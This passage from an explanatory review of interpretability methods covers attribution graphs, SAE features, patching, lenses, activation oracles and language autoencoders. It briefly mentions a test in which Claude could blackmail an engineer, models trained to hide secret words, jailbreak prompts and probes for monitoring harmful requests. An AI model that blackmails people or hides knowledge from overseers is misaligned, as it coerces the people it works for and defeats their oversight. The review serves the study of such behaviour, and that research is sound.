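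In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

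The swap is the best evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Activation patching makes similar swaps without features. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Their interventions also pushed features to negative values, which the features never take in normal use.

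Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second when the first feature was removed. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more in later layers. Long chains of steps in a graph are therefore less reliable than single links.

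Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, which include the planning of rhymes, are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Three kinds of omission explain many of the failures:

- **Attention patterns.** The graph takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, it traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but couldn't explain how the model had picked out 1945 as the correct year.
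- **Reconstruction error.** For a request to write malware in garbled spelling, which the model refused, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.
- **Inactive features.** Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Their absence can be the reason the model answers at all, but the graph shows only active features.

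### Are there "reasoning features"?

The Dallas graph covers a single token, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Several groups have looked for SAE features that represent parts of the reasoning process, such as doubting or checking a result.

Galichin and colleagues started from vocabulary. They compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the chains and suggested uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored every feature:

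ReasonScore = p_near × H^0.7 − p_elsewhere

Here p_near is the feature's share of all feature activation from two tokens before any of these words to three after, and p_elsewhere is its share in the rest of the text. H is an entropy between 0 and 1 that is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words. The researchers read examples for the 200 top-scoring features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

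The score selects features that are active around certain words, so the examples alone cannot show whether a feature represents reflection or just the word "however". Galichin and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. First, they steered the model by strengthening one feature at a time. Six of the features improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is only four more correct answers because the benchmark has 30 problems. They chose most of the features based on their results on MATH-500, another of the three benchmarks, so the gains on that benchmark partly reflect this selection.

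Second, they looked for the 46 features in SAEs trained on different combinations of model and text. None appeared with the base model and ordinary text, 4% appeared with the base model and chains of thought, and 51–60% appeared with the reasoning model and chains of thought, depending on the order of training. This links the features to post-training, but post-training also gave the model its habit of writing "wait" and "however".

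*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why SAEs might favour such words. In an invented example, an activation has strength 1 in the direction for "wait" and strength 0.1 in each of 100 other perpendicular directions, which together represent the reasoning. Both parts have the same squared length. With λ = 0.2 and directions of length 1, the loss is lowest when the SAE subtracts 0.1 from every strength. This leaves "wait" at 0.9 and reduces the other 100 strengths to zero. The paper proves more generally, for a simplified SAE, that less of a pattern is kept when it is spread over more directions, with an upper limit that shrinks exponentially.

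They then tested actual features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, including those with only small effects. In the 14 combinations in the paper's main text, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

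Gemini 3 Pro then looked for counterexamples for the features that the inserted words had not activated. For each feature, it had up to ten rounds to write text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 248 features passed. The test is demanding, and it would be useful to know whether a feature with an uncontroversial meaning, such as Texas, could pass it.

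Ma and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek model that Galichin and colleagues had used, with the same SAE. In that model, 77% of the features they selected responded to inserted words on one dataset and 59% on the other. But they selected features by a different criterion, so these are not necessarily the 46 from the earlier study. Their steering experiment, which covered three features in a Gemma chat model, is also inconclusive. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but steering one of the features lowered accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%.

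A difference in activation between two kinds of text is therefore not enough to label a feature a "reasoning feature". Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. Nikankin and colleagues' probes, which predicted a step's importance from all layers together, could use such information.

### SAEs against simple probes

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them mainly on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). Others were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected probes built on a few SAE features to handle the new prompts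 better, because there would be fewer accidental patterns for them to learn.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better on the new prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. With about 20 features, they did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. On the new prompts, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one on the original activations, and 0.039 lower after the chat training.

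Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

One reply is that the comparison tests SAEs on the wrong job, because a probe needs a researcher who already knows what to look for, while an SAE may reveal something unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues make this case for feature-based methods in general, arguing that simple tools can often test a hypothesis but coming up with the right one is usually harder. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, SAE features revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. The researchers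 corrected this before the comparison, and the correction helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws about as well without SAEs.

Smith and colleagues raise another possibility, that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the SAE might be describing the model correctly, while the probe combines many concepts into one useful direction. Even so, anyone who wanted to monitor harmful requests would do better with the probe.

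### Back to neurons

SAEs and transcoders add a second network, with its own errors, between the researcher and the model. The main justification for using them was that neurons are too hard to interpret. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an early attempt to have GPT-4 describe the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. A short description accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity in only 5,203 cases, or 1.7%.

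Cammarata's October 2026 essay disputes this justification, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and weak tools, and reports that an improved architecture with the same model size and training data makes 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

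The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes some reactions to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the post misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton's objection could hold even if individual neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron represents doesn't explain how they work together.

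Evidence from language models is mixed on whether each neuron represents one concept or several. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuronScope* that neurons responding to several distinct concepts are widespread. Studies may disagree partly because they count different things, since Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron has two meanings judged by its inputs but only one function judged by its output.

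An answer can also be traced through neurons instead of features, though this may take more parts. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons in readability and graph quality. But Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Transluce, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough. According to *Literature Review*, a blog post about the paper, the method relies on a newer attribution technique and on the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's output. Using the activations matters because the output is a residual stream vector, whose individual coordinates may not mean anything.

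If these results extend to longer answers, researchers could trace those answers through the model's own neurons, without a transcoder or its reconstruction error. They would still have to explain the attention patterns, and they would probably have more units to examine, since inneratom-ai's neuron count for the largest Gemma 3 model is over 1,000 times the number of features that the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used per token. This ratio is only a rough guide to the extra work because the models and the tolerated errors differ.

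## How does activation patching test whether the model uses what is found?

Probes, features and attribution scores suggest which activations matter to an answer. Activation patching tests these suggestions by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The altered prompt is "The Louvre is in", which has the same form but a different answer, "Paris". A researcher then takes these steps:

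1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP's output at one position, with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

The altered prompt determines what the test can find. The Louvre prompt isolates the landmark, whereas an Italian version of the clean prompt would isolate the language. The test misses components that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the model could not answer without them.

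A common metric is the difference between the two answers' scores, m = score(Rome) − score(Paris). Researchers often normalise the result:

effect = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_clean − m_altered)

Suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt and −6 on the altered one, and patching one MLP output from the clean run into the altered run raises m to −1. The effect is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5. The patch moves m halfway to its clean value, but the model would still answer "Paris" because m is negative.

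### Sufficient or necessary?

Patching clean activations into an altered run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching altered activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. In the second test, a value near 1 on the same scale means the model kept the answer, and a value near 0 means the patch removed it.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B.

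| What C requires | Single patches that restore the answer | Single patches that destroy the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | C | A, B or C |
| Either A or B | A, B or C | C |

If C requires both A and B, restoring only A doesn't restore C, because B still has its altered value. If either input is enough, damaging only A doesn't disrupt C, because B is intact.

A component can be sufficient to restore an answer when patched and still depend on earlier components, because its clean activation already reflects what they computed. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Patching in only the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", though the neuron could not have computed that output without the head.

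*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a successful patch the discovery of "the mechanism", because other components may also be sufficient. It recommends testing in both directions.

### Path patching, ablation and steering

An ordinary patch affects everything the model computes afterwards, while path patching passes the new value to only one later component. This can distinguish two cases that otherwise look identical. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B uses A's value to strengthen or weaken that effect. Patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

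Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, so it needs no second prompt. It is less specific than patching, since a component might affect the reply to the Colosseum prompt only because it detects English.

Steering adds a vector to an activation, often the difference between two averages:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for two kinds of prompt, and α sets the steering strength. If steering works, the direction can change the model's behaviour, but the model may not use that direction without steering.

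A researcher can also patch a single direction v, of length 1, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

The direction v might come from a probe or an SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains v so that the patch changes the output in the intended way. A related method swaps the coordinates that the Jacobian lens assigns to particular words.

Patching every location separately is expensive. In a 36-layer model, a 1,000-token conversation has 36,000 residual stream vectors, and each patch requires another run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

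change in m ≈ (a_clean − a_altered) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient comes from the altered run, so the method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Like the gradient attribution described earlier, it can be very inaccurate when the model responds nonlinearly. It is most useful for choosing which patches to run in full.

### Misleading metrics and backup components

Suppose a patch in the Colosseum example only destroys the model's knowledge of the landmark, so that "Rome" and "Paris" get equal scores. Then the score difference m is 0 and the effect is 0.6, higher than for the MLP whose patch moved the model halfway. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's score as well as the difference.

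Probability and accuracy have different problems as metrics. Adding 2 to an answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy doesn't change until the patch alters the model's top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several metrics, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the scores.

A component can also look unimportant because others compensate for its loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated one of these heads, backup heads took over the copying. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a later study by McGrath and colleagues, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found that backups made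 up for about 70% of a lost contribution. Removing a component that adds 1 to the score would then lower the score by only about 0.3.

Either a component or its backup is enough to produce the answer, so patching clean activations into an altered run is more likely to reveal backups. Researchers can also look for them by damaging several components at once. Some heads consistently lower the correct answer's score, and an analysis that leaves them out may seem to explain more than 100% of the model's performance.

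### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

An intervention can produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across a wide range of methods, and cites experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, some of which multiplied feature values by up to 15. Patching with a matched prompt usually distorts activations less than ablation does. *reward-lens* (2026), a patching library for models that score replies, checks for this distortion.

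Unnatural activations matter most when they make the model give the expected answer in an unexpected way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output is always x. The first value has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

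In the run with x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We patch in the run with x = 5 along the direction midway between the first two values. The runs differ by 4 in the first value, and the patch adds half of that difference to each of the first two, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if this direction carried x, even though the third value, which does carry x, hasn't changed.

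Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They patched between versions with the first two names in opposite orders to try to make the model favour the wrong name. They measured the percentage fall in the score difference between the right and wrong names.

| What they patched | Fall in score difference |
|---|---|
| The whole layer-8 MLP | −8% |
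| One direction in that MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its mostly disconnected part | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is what the layer's output matrix maps to zero, so patching it alone has no effect. The corresponding part in the residual stream is only mostly disconnected, since patching it alone still lowered the score difference by 13.9%. If a direction carries information that the model uses, removing the disconnected part from it should make little difference. The residual stream direction passed this test, but the MLP direction failed. Another useful check is to compare the result with a patch of the whole MLP, which showed here that the MLP normally contributes almost nothing to the effect.

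Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network gives the objection some support, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that a similar change in a real model would have to mix activations from different components. However an illusion is defined, the 46.7% result does not measure what the MLP normally does.

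In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often patches succeed through hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure they were inactive on all the test prompts. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways.

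Two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from normal ones did no better than chance at detecting such patches on the pronoun task. Liu and Chen instead restrict every later MLP neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the patch's effect disappears, that effect depended on unnatural activity. This test worked well when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

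In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed the check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% failed in one setting, a subject–verb agreement task, but Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal there. Ordinary patches probably fail less often than that, although the check could have missed some hidden pathways.

### Moving features from a chain-of-thought run

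In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI-26), Chen, Plaat and van Stein used patching to study reasoning in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Both are base models without chat training and are much smaller than today's leading chat models.

Chen and colleagues gave the models school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using a direct-answer prompt that contained only the problem and a chain-of-thought prompt that also included three examples with step-by-step solutions. They used SAEs to split the layer-2 activation at the last token into features. They then took the features that differed most between the two runs, copied their values from the chain-of-thought run into the direct-answer run, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

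In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, moving 20 features usually raised the log-probability. With the larger of two SAE dictionaries, moving two features raised it by more than 3.2. In the 70-million-parameter model, the effects varied widely. Sometimes the log-probability fell sharply, and moving more features tended to make the result worse.

In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread across many features. But the gain may have little to do with reasoning. The worked examples may make the model more likely to produce a number, which would raise the log-probability of wrong numbers as well as the correct one. Comparing the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a plausible wrong number would test this, as would moving features from a run on a different problem.

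Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt. Unless they used a single SAE for both runs in a swap, a feature in one run may not correspond to the feature with the same number in the other.

The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning of its own. The results suggest that prompts with worked examples change the larger model's activations in a way that makes correct answers more likely, but they do not show that either model uses the steps of a chain of thought to reach its answer.

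### Can several mechanisms pass the same test?

*Position* (2026) argues that patching studies often rely on unstated assumptions, including that the patched components account for every causal pathway. In practice they rarely do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit (a set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. More seriously, even a circuit that explains all of the variation may not identify a single mechanism.

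In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for each case in which only one is true.

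The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical operations. They also used patching to test two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. These counts overstate how many different explanations there are, because they count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons twice, but the two algorithms that passed the same causal test are different.

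Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer. A chat model is far larger but also has far more to do, so it is hard to predict whether it would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to such models, but say that anyone who believes it disappears at scale needs to show why. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an answer, but it would not show how the model reached it.

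Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a model follows a given algorithm, researchers patch the activations that are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. This requires a map from activations to variables, which is linear in DAS. Sutter and colleagues prove that with a sufficiently flexible map, and under fairly mild further assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task.

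Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with random weights, which could not complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The patches still matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time. As with Hewitt and Liang's flexible probes, a researcher can credit the model with computation that the map performs. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained. This is one reason to prefer them, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference.

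Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof and hold that a network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child decides whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by comparing the pictures within each pair, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the pictures.

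Sutter and colleagues' own results show that this requirement helps somewhat, since their nonlinear maps did poorly on names that had not appeared in training. It helps less with the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs apart from small amounts of noise. A chat model can receive an unlimited variety of prompts, so researchers have many more chances to find one where two rival explanations predict different answers.

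## Can activations be translated into words?

Patching can show that an activation matters to an answer, but a researcher first needs some idea of what the activation represents. Two kinds of methods help with this by turning activations into text. Lenses list single words, while verbalizers are language models that describe an activation in sentences.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which normally turns only the final vector into token scores, to the residual stream vector h from an intermediate layer:

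logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top few tokens.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in an intermediate layer as in the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the model, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but not earlier. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to identify Mars as an unstated step before answering "red". The logit lens listed both words in the later layers, but in layers less than 58% of the way through the model it listed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

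The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. It computes softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)), where the matrix A and the constant vector b are trained to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On the Mars prompt, this lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, displacing "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues describe this as skipping ahead to the output. In the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came from b, which is the same for every input.

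### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, also uses one matrix per layer. But the matrix comes from measuring how activations affect later ones, not from training a predictor:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the residual stream vector at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes for a small change in one coordinate of h_t. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The lens is then

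J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is a "J-lens vector", the direction in that layer associated with one token.

Averaging over contexts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses a concept in one particular prompt. The numbers in this invented example show how much a small push along a "Mars" direction changes the scores of four words.

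| Context | "Mars" | "red" | "fourth" | "Phobos" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the planet? | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| What is its place from the Sun? | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Name one of its moons. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A story about a space mission | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Using the Jacobian from the first prompt alone, the direction's label would be "red". Averaging the Jacobians over the four contexts gives "Mars", even though another word had the largest effect in three of them.

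The J-lens is less prone to skipping ahead because it uses derivatives. Suppose an early activation contains a cue that the question is about a planet's colour, and the answer in the training texts is usually "red" when this cue is present. A regression will give the cue a large weight for "red" because the cue predicts the answer. But if later layers compute the answer from other information, changing the cue doesn't affect the score of "red", so the derivative is zero.

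Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the multi-step questions, and large on the other four. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want the lens to reveal intermediate steps.

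The J-lens is an approximation based on the average effect of small changes, so it can misrepresent a concept whose effect depends strongly on context. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether those lists are noise or content they fail to recognise.

### The J-space

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so almost any activation is some combination of them. To pick out a smaller region, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the J-space of a layer as the set of points

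c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

where v₁ to v_k are any k of the layer's J-lens vectors. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. They usually use at most 25, which is about how many vectors they found to be meaningfully active at once.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional space has three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k is 1. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), so the activation's J-space component is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the J-space component accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in activations. A list of words from the J-lens therefore leaves out most of what an activation contains, though the omitted part may matter less for what the model can put into words.

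### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it cannot name a concept that takes several tokens. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the lens listed "black" and "ext", apparently the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists relate. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", they might be parts of one thought or three separate thoughts.

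Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. One was the "template lens", for which Claude wrote short passages that each stop just before one of about 12,700 common words. For each word, the researchers averaged the activations at the ends of its passages, then adjusted the average to emphasise what distinguishes it from the others. This lens listed "blackmail" directly. It sometimes skipped ahead, as the tuned lens does, probably because both lenses are based on which activations precede a word rather than on what the activations cause.

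The "oracle lens" uses a language model to propose whole phrases whose template-like vectors add up to approximately the activation. On the blackmail example, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in rescaled activations from Claude Haiku 4.5. It requires training two additional models, which makes it similar to the verbalizers below in design and in the compute it needs.

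### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on earlier work that trained such models for narrow tasks. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under study. A prompt to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark before the sentence is a placeholder for one activation v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder:

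h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This adds v with its length adjusted to match that of h. The oracle then writes its answer like any other chat model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a hidden instruction that the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, a task that requires no human labels.

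The researchers then tested the oracles on versions of the target models with hidden knowledge. In one test, they used 20 versions of a Gemma chat model that each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the model's internals. Across three such tests, the oracles beat all earlier methods that used internals, but in one test a method that used only the model's text did better.

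An oracle could do well without reading any hidden reasoning, either by recovering the target's input from the activations and answering from that (text inversion) or by drawing on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised these concerns in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* and devised a test for text inversion. They trained a target model on facts about fictional people, then gave it a prompt containing only a person's name. Earlier verbalizers did barely better than chance at naming the person's favourite food and other attributes. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, their oracles scored about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracles' training data, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations, though they missed most.

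Oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of doubt, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) shows that some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. On a yes-or-no question about flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No". But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

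Bauer and colleagues also reduced invented answers by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping the answer only if at least eight agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. Their new training questions are about the part of a chain of thought that the target model has not yet written, which makes text inversion less useful. Even so, they found that in many settings a researcher could learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

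### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

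L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activation. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because words can't change by small amounts and so the reconstruction error has no gradient back through the text. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor recovers the activation most accurately. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start of training.

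Both models begin as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h comes from. A plain copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word's embedding, so the researchers first gave both models a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

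The warm start also affects how we should read the descriptions. They often mention what the target model expects or considers, a style the NLAs first learned from guesses that Claude made from the text alone.

### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares one activation with another, so it doesn't measure whether the text is true. The verbalizer can write anything that helps the reconstructor, including a private code or a falsehood close to the truth. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Qwen model. The source text said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they could still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about someone's real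 name and roughly how it is spelled.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's expected squared error is 2 with or without the description. They changed the reconstructor's task to removing noise from a corrupted copy of the activation, which rewards such information. In their experiments, this limited the growth of unsupported claims during training but did not eliminate them.

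Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations relied on a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information. They also edited an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words. They used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited texts into activations, then added the difference between the two to Claude's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is causal evidence for the theme of the explanation, but not for every sentence in it.

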